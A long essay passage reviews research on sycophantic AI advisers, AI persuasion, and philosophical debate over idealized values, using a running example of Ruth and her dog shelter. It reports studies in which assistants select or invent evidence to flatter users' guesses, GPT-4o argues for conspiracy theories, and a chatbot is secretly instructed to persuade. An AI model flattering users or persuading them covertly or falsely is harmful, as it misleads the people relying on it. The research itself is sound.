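The example would work even if Ruth did not want a particular answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this mathematically. Suppose a perfectly logical person tells an AI her best guess, and the AI replies with examples made to fit that guess instead of examples drawn from the world. If she treats them as independent evidence, she will grow more and more confident. But across many such people, the share who have the right answer will not increase.

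They tested this by having an AI show 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and ask them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". Each person made three guesses, said how sure they were of each one, and saw a new sequence between guesses. Four of the five groups differed in how the AI chose the new sequences.

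| How the AI chose new sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked (unmodified GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the unmodified assistant did about as badly as those whose assistant had instructions to confirm their guesses. In the fifth group, the AI had instructions to praise people's thinking but not about which sequences to show, and 11.8 percent of people found the rule. So the choice of examples may matter more than the praise. The random list worked best partly because it made people lose confidence in their first guess, though most of them never found the rule. More people in that group left before giving a final confidence rating, so the comparison of confidence is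 less certain.

Every sequence in the first three rows obeyed the true rule, so the AI could keep people from finding it without showing them anything false. People often test moral principles similarly, by applying them to cases. Suppose Ruth's principle is that we owe most to the animals that depend on us. An adviser that offers dogs, cats and retired horses as examples will make her surer of it. But if the adviser mentions farm pigs, which depend on people for everything, she will see that the principle covers far more than she thought.

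The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. Batista and Griffiths think the effect on deep beliefs could be weaker, because those beliefs are harder to shift, or stronger, because companies train models heavily to avoid offending people on such subjects.

### A warning is not enough

In simulations, telling users that an AI may flatter them helps, but only partly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain why some people come to hold bizarre beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Their simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true. In each round, she says which one she leans toward, and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true piece at random. A sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports what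 she just said. The user then updates her belief exactly as probability theory requires. The researchers counted how often she became 99 percent sure of the false claim within 100 rounds.

Users who trusted the chatbot became convinced of a false claim more often than they did with an impartial one, even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of them became convinced. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced this risk but did not eliminate it.

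The researchers then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but had to infer how often from its replies. These users were misled much less often, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that could only select true evidence misled them more than one that could also invent evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect. When the chatbot could invent evidence, the risk fell once more than about half its replies were sycophantic, because users noticed the sycophancy.

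The user in the last column of the ten-considerations table is safe because she knows exactly how her adviser chooses. A warning tells people much less. The simulated users had no other source of information, whereas Ruth can talk to a friend or read a book. But they also had no stake in the answer and made no reasoning mistakes, so real people could do worse.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also supports this, with three experiments on political conversations involving 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's views more extreme and more certain. People also came to rate themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. They thought the sycophantic answers were better, and they were more willing to use that AI again. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots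 inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the conversations because the AI validated them. The researchers warn of people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI", and this blindness causes the harm in the ten-considerations example.

It is less clear whether ordinary assistants have this effect outside a puzzle, because Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. It also raised objections, whereas people in the number puzzle saw only the sequences the AI showed them.

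### The same adviser as a critic

An AI that makes excuses easy to get also makes it easy to get objections. Ruth can paste in her favorite argument, ask what is wrong with it and get an expert reply within seconds. She could even try Schwitzgebel and Ellis's second test on herself by asking the adviser to rewrite her case for putting dogs first as a case for putting parrots first. If the new version doesn't persuade her, her love of dogs probably explains much of the original's appeal.

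But she has to want to know, and even that may not be enough. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that people who examine their own reasoning for bias usually find none, and may become more confident than before. They are more hopeful about exposure to counterarguments and other perspectives, which an AI can provide if someone asks.

Other people can also use their own AI to check her reasons. Williams suspects that people need reasons for their beliefs because they may have to defend them in an argument. If so, how good the reasons must be depends on the audience, and an audience with a capable adviser is hard to fool. It would soon reject Dana's story about wet newspapers. In the experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully and showed less bias, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify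 themselves. A friend who questions Ruth after she has made up her mind may therefore be too late.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis concede that a community can benefit from stubborn advocates, who make sure each view gets its best defense. But they worry that rationalizers' biases may not be spread evenly across views, and a bias that nearly everyone shares would meet little opposition.

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defends rationalizing as a way of learning. In one example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has invented a reason that is true but played no part in what it did. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. Instincts, habits and social norms often guide people well even when they don't know why. By inventing reasons for what they have done, people turn some of that guidance into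 beliefs they can use elsewhere. If Ruth asked an adviser to explain ten years of her donations, she might learn, for instance, that she trusts charities whose work she can see.

*Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), a reply to Cushman, objects that this isn't the typical form of rationalization and that the theory obscures the harm rationalization does. Dana, after all, wasn't drawing a lesson from a wise instinct. Another problem is that Cushman's case rests on instincts and habits that help people survive and reproduce, and an instinct can do that without being any guide to which animals matter morally.

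Invented reasons can also change people for the worse. In another reply to Cushman, the philosopher Neil Levy mentions cult members who become more committed after a prophecy fails, apparently to make sense of what they have given up. A third reply describes experiments in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices. Many people didn't notice, gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made, and later shifted their attitudes to match those choices. So an adviser that told Ruth what values her donations revealed might lead her to adopt values she hadn't held before.

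### How to tell which effect is stronger

An experiment could test whether capable AI advisers mainly supply rationalizations or mainly expose bad arguments. Suppose pairs of strangers earn a bonus together, with one randomly assigned to work longer and the other to produce more. Researchers then ask each person what a fair split would be. Those who worked longer will probably say that hours should count for more, and those who produced more will probably say that output should. Because the roles were assigned at random, the gap between their answers measures self-serving reasoning. Some pairs would then consult a weak AI, some a strong one and some none. The gap should widen as the AI improves if capable advisers mainly supply rationalizations, and narrow if they mainly expose bad arguments.

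Conlon and Schwardmann's result favors the second prediction, but the leanings in their study were people's own and may have rested on good reasons.

After the conversation, researchers could also show people that the argument they found most convincing contained a serious error. People who had relied on it should become less sure. If they stay just as confident and ask the AI for a replacement, the argument was probably a rationalization. Researchers could also check records of ordinary conversations to see how often people ask for objections to an answer they like, because an AI's skill at finding flaws makes little difference if they rarely ask.

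Ultimate values are harder to study in this way, since nobody can randomly assign Ruth a love of dogs. But researchers could vary what people must give up if they reach a moral conclusion. They might tell half the participants that anyone who decides eating pork is wrong will have to give it up for a month, then ask all of them to discuss with an AI whether it is wrong. If the half who were told this asked for more arguments for eating pork, and found them more convincing, the prospect of giving it up would be the most likely explanation.

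## What happens when an AI does challenge people's views

Suppose Ruth's adviser tells her that dogs shouldn't come first, and she hears it out. The third of the four links is whether she takes the argument seriously. In experiments where an AI argued openly against people's opinions, people usually moved toward the AI's side, sometimes by a lot. Most of these experiments concern conspiracy theories, government policies and feelings about the other political party. A few concern giving to charity or eating meat, which are closer to Ruth's case.

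### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), talking with an AI for about eight minutes reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against it, responding to each person's own evidence. Belief fell less among people who said the theory was important to their view of the world, but it fell even among those who called it extremely important. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change such beliefs because they satisfy a need, such as for certainty or for feeling unique.

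In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned of errors in the study's public dataset and inconsistencies in how the researchers had screened participants, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data for 2,044 believers that September, and the main results hardly changed. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the main results in two independent experiments.

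The result fits Kunda's theory that people can keep believing what they want only while they can make a reasonable case for it. The AI had enough information to rebut the particular evidence each person relied on, which a friend usually can't do.

Some of the benefit may carry over to new questions. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), an AI talked to people who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Their belief fell by 0.38 standard deviations compared with people who read a fact sheet or discussed something else. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, they were also half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about that attempt. Analysis of the conversations suggests that the AI had encouraged caution and critical thinking as well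 as rebutting claims. If an adviser could teach Ruth to examine her own reasons in this way, it would help her more than correcting any single mistake.

It is less clear that appealing to people's values makes an AI much more persuasive. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI that tailored its arguments to each person's values reduced these beliefs no more than one that tailored only its information. But correcting facts can change attitudes with a moral side. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that the dialogues also made people view Jews more favorably.

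### Talking people into them

An AI that changes people's minds can make their views worse as well as better. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and was about as effective in both directions.

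People liked the AI that misled them more than the one that told them the truth. They thought its arguments were stronger and its manner more collaborative, and they saw it as no more biased. It had the advantage of supporting a theory they already found plausible, so this result resembles the higher ratings people gave to agreeable assistants.

Other results favored the truth. Belief changes of 40 points or more were more than twice as common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory as when it argued for one. People who had come to believe a falsehood gave it up when the AI's claims were corrected in a second conversation, and they ended up more skeptical than they had started. The newer GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. When GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points when arguing for them,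 but still lowered belief by 11.0 when arguing against them.

The table uses these figures to show how far an adviser would move people toward the truth on average, depending on how often it argues for the right side.

| How often the adviser argues for the truth | Free to lie | Told to use only accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | −0.8 points | +3.2 points |
| 80% of the time | +7.0 points | +7.9 points |
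| Always | +12.1 points | +11.0 points |

An adviser that can lie and is right only half the time doesn't help its users, however persuasive it is. Requiring accuracy helps most when the adviser is often wrong and makes little difference when it is usually right.

Requiring an AI adviser to be honest would probably help less with ethics than with conspiracy theories. An honest advocate has few true facts to offer for a false conspiracy theory, but may have many for a mistaken moral view. The adviser would therefore need good moral judgment as well as honesty and skill.

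### Beating debaters and fundraisers

By 2026, AI was more persuasive in text conversations than the best humans researchers could find. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. They measured how much each changed people's agreement with positions on British policy. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win large prizes, but they shifted agreement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 13 for the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

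The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The researchers can't say why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

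Only some of these explanations are reassuring. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. If Ruth can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones about housing or taxes, she may find it even harder to tell a sound moral argument from a merely clever one.

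Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

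This shows that an AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the sums are small. It doesn't show that the AI changed anyone's values. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Most participants presumably already thought that helping children was good, and Claude persuaded them that their money would help. Claude would have challenged their values if it had argued that they should care about children abroad as much as about their own.

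### When an ally disagrees

Calvert and Elga gave reasons to take dissent more seriously when it comes from a like-minded adviser. In a related experiment, reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

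People's positions on the issue became neither more moderate nor more extreme when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them or when one from the other party agreed. But the gap between how warmly they felt toward their own party and toward the other, measured on a 100-point scale, was smaller in both cases than when their own party's chatbot agreed with them. It was 3.1 points smaller when their own party's chatbot disagreed, mainly because they felt cooler toward their own party, and 5.3 points smaller when the other party's chatbot agreed, mainly because they felt warmer toward the other party.

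So an ally's dissent didn't have the special force the theories predict. But the test was weak because the conversations lasted only four exchanges and the chatbot had no record of good advice. People also thought the unexpected chatbots were less typical of the party they claimed to support. Ruth would have more reason to listen to an adviser that had shared her outlook and helped her for years.

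People were less satisfied when their own side disagreed with them than when it agreed, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They disliked an opponent who disagreed about as much. However, they were still fairly willing to talk politics with their own side again, and much less willing to talk with the other side.

People may find it easier to disagree with an AI than with a human opponent. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) offered people a choice between discussing immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and reflecting for some time on their own death. On average, people found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes when a chatbot represented the other party.

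In another of their experiments, people who had just talked to such a chatbot were slightly more willing to talk to a real opponent. Sixty-seven percent chose that over three minutes reflecting on death, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed cats and dogs. The chatbot also gave people a more accurate idea of what the other side believes, even though the views it expressed were more extreme than those of the voters it represented.

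People in these conversations set out to learn how their opponents think, and nobody was trying to change their views. That may be a useful way to begin a moral challenge. Ruth might refuse to hear why she should stop putting dogs first, but still be curious about why someone else puts pigs first.

### An hour on the ethics of meat

The best evidence that moral argument changes conduct comes from a classroom study that didn't involve AI. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in California into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing against eating meat, could watch an optional video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other group did the same on charitable giving. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

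Before the classes, 52 percent of purchases of about $5 or more contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 percent among students who had studied the ethics of meat and stayed at 52 percent among the others. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the students who had studied the ethics of meat said that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the classes would not detectably change what students bought. His two co-authors, one of whom is the best-known philosophical critic of meat eating, had predicted that they would. Because the three disagreed beforehand, they are less likely to have designed the study to get the answer they wanted.

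It is unclear what persuaded the students. All the instructors of the sessions on meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Students may have responded to a teacher they liked, or to video footage of farms, as much as to the argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the exercise with 730 students and showed the video to only half of them. According to Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the students again came to view factory farming more negatively, pledged to eat more plants and did so in the dining halls.

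The evidence from philosophers is less encouraging. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* describes a survey in which almost 60 percent of ethics professors said that eating meat is wrong, compared with 19.6 percent of professors outside philosophy. The groups differed much less in how much meat they reported eating. People may find it easier to accept a moral argument than to live by it for decades. The survey is only loosely comparable to the study of students, which used receipts rather than self-reports.

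The argument about meat is also an easier challenge than the one Ruth faces. Rachels starts from a principle most readers already accept, that it is wrong to cause pain without a good reason, so a student who is persuaded has applied her own values more consistently. Ruth's adviser would have to persuade her that the principle she lives by is mistaken.

AI can also change people's moral views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) as evidence of this. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* changed moral views too, but its purpose was hidden from participants, so they couldn't knowingly accept or reject the challenge.

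### How long the changes last

Some of these changes lasted months, while others disappeared within a week. The figure for how long students kept buying less meat comes from Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, a report on an early version of the first study.

| What changed | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | About 20% lower | About the same after 2 months |
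| Opinion on a policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 21.3 pence more per £1 | None detectable after 4.5 months |
| Preference for one's own party (Kim and colleagues) | 3 to 5 points lower | None detectable after a month |
| Democrats' warmth toward Republicans (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | 0.46 standard deviations | 0.05 after a week, not clearly different from zero |
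| Purchases containing meat (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | Down from 52% to 45% | No sign of a rebound over 2 months |

Conspiracy beliefs may stay weaker because people remember that a key piece of evidence was false and seldom hear anyone defend it afterwards. On policy, people keep hearing both sides, which dilutes the effect of any one conversation. It is harder to explain why the students kept buying less meat when the canteen customers in Epperson and Gerster's study returned to their old habits within two weeks. The students were given an argument and a discussion as well as facts, which may have given them a reason to persist. But the two studies differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

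One conversation may not be enough to change a moral commitment permanently. But Ruth could talk to her adviser every day, and repetition might make the effect last, though only if the subject keeps coming up.

### A challenge slipped into ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated arguments in something close to everyday use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version throughout, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

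Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect was just detectable on a more sensitive scale, at 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations on the more sensitive scale.

Much of the difference arose because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention of it. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a topic related to jobs and money, and had added economic news and suggested questions partway through. Among people who heard the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically devoted about 54 words to basic income over a whole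 conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and those words came in the middle of a discussion of something else.

The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people had heard the covert arguments weeks before the survey. This difference in timing explains only part of the gap. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

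A company that wanted its assistant to make people reconsider their priorities could therefore expect little from passing remarks. Users of the covert chatbot also found it slightly more biased than users of the ordinary one did, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Users may like open persuasion even less. Velez and colleagues took the messages that had prompted covert arguments and generated openly persuasive replies to them. A publicly available preference model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on users' ratings might therefore remove open persuasion, the more effective kind of challenge, first.

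People who hope for wiser advisers don't mean ones that argue covertly, since people can't weigh a challenge fairly if they don't know they're being challenged. If an adviser told Ruth that it would sometimes question her goals, she could prepare to listen or decide not to use it.

### People who would have stayed away

Except for the covert chatbot, which relied on people to raise a related subject, these experiments assigned people a challenge to their views and paid them to take part, so they can't show who would have chosen to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't choose such conversations may respond differently. Kim and colleagues doubt that committed partisans would seek out a chatbot that defies their expectations.

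People who avoid challenges to their views could be harder to persuade than average because their minds are made up, or easier because they have heard fewer of the arguments. An experiment that only assigns people to a challenge averages the responses of those who would have avoided it with the responses of those who wouldn't.

Researchers can separate a challenge's effect on people who would choose it from its effect on people who wouldn't by letting some participants choose. Suppose they randomly assign people to three groups. The first talks to a challenging adviser, the second discusses an unrelated topic, and the third may pick either conversation. Thirty percent of the third group pick the challenge. Compared with the second group, opinions move by 10 points on average in the first group and by 2 points in the third.

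Only 30 percent of the third group heard the challenge, so they must have moved by about 6.7 points each to produce the group's average of 2. The same proportion of the first group would have chosen to hear it, and they account for 2 points of that group's average of 10. The other 70 percent would have avoided the challenge, and they account for the remaining 8 points, which means they moved by about 11.4 points each. In this invented example, people who would avoid the challenge change their minds more than those who would choose it. The calculation assumes that choosing the challenge doesn't affect how people respond to it.

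Political scientists have run experiments of this kind on television news. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson found that partisan programs had less effect on opinion when viewers could switch to entertainment than when they had to watch. The programs also had more effect on people who had said beforehand that they preferred entertainment than on those who preferred news. In *Persuading the Enemy* (2019), Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues combined stated preferences, free choice and random assignment in one experiment. They found that partisan programs can influence people who wouldn't normally watch them, and that programs from the other side can sometimes bring opposing viewers closer together.

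If the same is true of AI, a preference for agreeable advisers does more harm than the persuasion experiments suggest, because some of the people who would be most affected by a challenge never hear one. But many people who skip political news are bored by it and have weak opinions, which makes them easy to influence. Ruth, by contrast, would avoid her adviser's question because she has given ten years to the shelter and might have to stop. An experiment on moral challenge would need to ask people why they would rather not hear it, since someone who fears an argument may respond quite differently from someone who finds it dull.

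## Whether people would act on superhuman advice about their own values

In the persuasion experiments, an AI argued about a government policy, a conspiracy theory or a small donation. An adviser that reasoned about ethics better than any human might tell Ruth that for ten years she has cared most about the wrong thing, which would be much harder to hear. Nobody has tested how people respond to advice like that, but philosophers have argued about it, and psychologists have studied how much people trust and follow AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to an uncle.

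### Four premises

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such advice would be enough. Their argument has four premises.

1. Superhuman advice will remove many errors of fact and logic.
2. People start from different values and trust different ways of reflecting, so they can still disagree once those errors are gone.
3. Many people want only constrained reflection, and some want none.
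4. Few people want to do good de dicto, so few would change their aims on learning that something else was better.

They conclude that advice alone won't bring most people to the right moral view and move them to act on it.

They accept that advice will remove errors, and they expect that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But they compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will be close together whichever directions they take. After 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, which may be the only reason they agree today.

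Whether people would drift apart depends on whether anything pulls them together. Suppose two people each take 10,000 one-metre steps in random directions. They will typically end up about 140 metres apart. But if, before every step, good arguments pull each of them 1 percent of the way toward the same destination, they will typically stay about 10 metres apart, however long they walk. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a pull could exist, for instance if the arguments for the correct moral view are much stronger than those for its rivals. They doubt that shared human preferences could supply it. A bias that everyone shares could also pull people together, so agreement wouldn't prove that their view was correct.

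Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a very high standard, asking whether people would agree closely enough for the future to be nearly as good as possible. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Ruth's views could improve a great deal without coming to match other people's that closely. So the argument that people's views would diverge on reflection counts more against a near-perfect future than against the more modest hope that wise advice would improve people's views.

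The same is true of constrained reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill give examples of people who would reflect only within environmentalism, a religion or an overriding concern for human beings. An environmentalist who never questions the value of nature could still learn that she has neglected the oceans. Constraints also protect people from an adviser with bad values, but they do so by ruling out some corrections in advance, and those may be the most important ones.

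### The birthday present

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a thought experiment to show how little people may want to do good de dicto, that is, to do whatever turns out to be good. You are buying your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money differently, because you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. They ask whether you would do what your reflective self recommends.

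Most people would presumably buy the present. An experiment in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) suggests how common this partiality is. It had 1,030 people in Britain judge dilemmas, including some about whether to help a person close by or do more good elsewhere. In one, a man could give his savings to a charity that prevents malaria or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Only 22 percent favored the option that did the most good overall, and 67 percent favored the person closer to home. Because these were unreflective answers about an imaginary person's choice, they show how much many people's views would have to change, but not whether good advice would change them.

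The example is less damaging than it looks, because buying the present may not be a mistake. According to many moral theories, people have special duties to those they love, and people might still accept those duties after reflection. The present is also cheap, and someone who ignores her reflective self when buying a scarf might still follow its advice about her career.

Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people don't generally act as if they were profoundly ignorant about moral facts and eager to discover them. They want more of what they already like, including their own power. Superhuman advice would help them get more of these things, but wouldn't by itself give them a new reason to ask whether they should want them.

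### Avoiding the belief, or ignoring it

Suppose there are moral facts and an adviser knows them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing a moral claim necessarily motivates a person to act on it. Internalists say it does, at least to some degree, so someone who really believes stealing is wrong will be more averse to stealing. Externalists say a person could believe this and be no more averse to stealing than before.

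Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if moral beliefs motivate people to act, people may prefer not to acquire such beliefs, which may be why many of us dislike being lectured about how much we should give to charity. But if moral beliefs don't motivate people, they say, people may accept that they should give and still not do it.

The experiments on willful ignorance fit the first possibility, and the ethics professors who condemned eating meat more than they avoided it fit the second. But neither problem is universal, since most players looked at the hidden payoffs, and the students who studied the ethics of eating meat bought less of it.

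To avoid a belief, people also need some idea of what it will be. Ruth can guess where a conversation about pigs is heading and change the subject, but she can't do that with an argument no human has ever thought of. A superhuman adviser's most original points would therefore be the hardest to avoid, at least the first time she heard them.

### What "better" means

Whether advice has improved Ruth's values depends on what could make them wrong.

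| View of morality | Ruth's values improve if | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Realism: there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes | They move closer to those facts | She may avoid the facts, or believe them and not act |
| Simple subjectivism: the better outcome is the one she prefers | They can't, because her preferences set the standard | She can still be wrong about how to get what she prefers |
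| Idealized subjectivism: the better outcome is the one an idealized Ruth would prefer | They move closer to her idealized values | There may be many ways to idealize her, with different results |

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if moral facts exist, as realists believe, the problem is mainly motivation. The correct view would probably strike most people as weird, so they may not care about it even if they come to believe it. If what matters depends on each person, as subjectivists believe, the correct view for someone would be closer to what they already care about, and the problem is mainly that people have little reason to reach the same view. Each person would have to decide how much weight to give their intuitions against simple principles, how to resolve conflicts among their desires and how far to let reflection change their starting views, and different people could reasonably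 decide differently.

If we consider only Ruth, that disagreement isn't a failure. If her idealized self would put dogs first and her neighbor's would put opera first, good advice could improve both their lives by their own standards. Some values seem to work this way, since nobody thinks preferring vanilla ice cream is an error. Disagreement about the treatment of pigs is harder to accept, because the pigs are affected whichever values Ruth ends up with.

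### A wiser self with strange tastes

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why someone who accepts that her idealized values matter might still refuse to follow them, and asks whether she would be wrong to refuse.

The idea of an idealized self is attractive because it explains how people can be mistaken about their values without appealing to moral facts. Carlsmith's examples include Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a robot without feelings, and Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. It seems natural to say that Alfred should want what he would want if he knew the puppy was a robot, and that Harriet should want what she would want without her spite.

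But an idealized self that knows everything relevant would be very different from the actual person. Carlsmith imagines his own as "galaxy Joe", a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrored machines. He can't explain why to the ordinary Joe, except to say that this is "kind of like happiness" and compare it to abstract jazz. Offered a choice between that world and one full of puppies playing in the grass, Carlsmith feels drawn to the puppies, but galaxy Joe says choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

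Galaxy Joe might be seeing something precious, or he might have gone wrong. Carlsmith would agree with him after becoming him, but that doesn't settle which is true. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad inferences, yet turns nearly all its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her has to decide whether reading it would enlighten or corrupt her. She would say afterwards that it had enlightened her, but that isn't good evidence, because a brainwashed person would say the same of the brainwashing.

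So someone has to say which kinds of reflection count, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of deciding. Giving the person all the facts doesn't resolve conflicts between things she values for their own sake, and she might reach different values depending on the order in which she learned the facts. Letting her choose her own method of reflection fails if she is torn between methods, and it means she can't be wrong about the one she picks. Asking which method her idealized self would choose is circular, like using the best voting system to choose a voting system.

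Carlsmith concedes that many reasonable methods might lead to similar values, which would make the choice of method less important. If they don't, he thinks people can decide how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, and must partly create their values instead of discovering them.

If he is right, rejecting a reflective self's advice is only sometimes a mistake. If idealized Ruth says to leave the shelter because it secretly kills healthy dogs, Ruth would be wrong to ignore her, since they both want the dogs to live. But if idealized Ruth no longer cares about dogs after a million years of philosophy, Ruth can treat that as a reason to reconsider her priorities without taking it as an order. A moral realist would add that Ruth may still be wrong about the moral facts, however much authority she gives any version of herself.

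### Wanting to be different

The distinction between de re and de dicto motives can make people look more fixed than they are. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, such as a smoker's desire to stop craving cigarettes. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes aspirants, who work to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. Someone still bored by classical music might take a music course because she senses there is something in the music worth loving.

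Such people aren't trying to do whatever is best, but they aren't attached to all their present desires either. Ruth might want to be a more patient friend or to care more about strangers. An adviser could help her, and she might thank it for pointing out where she fell short. Wishes like these give people a reason to accept challenges to their values, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's four premises leave that reason out.

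They don't make people open to every change, however. People usually aspire to something whose value they can already partly see, and Ruth may have no wish to love dogs less. Carlsmith also asks why a second-order desire should take priority when it conflicts with an ordinary one, since both are just desires. Harriet's wish to be rid of her spite seems to deserve priority, but a man's wish to be rid of his pity for his enemies doesn't.

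### Explaining it slowly

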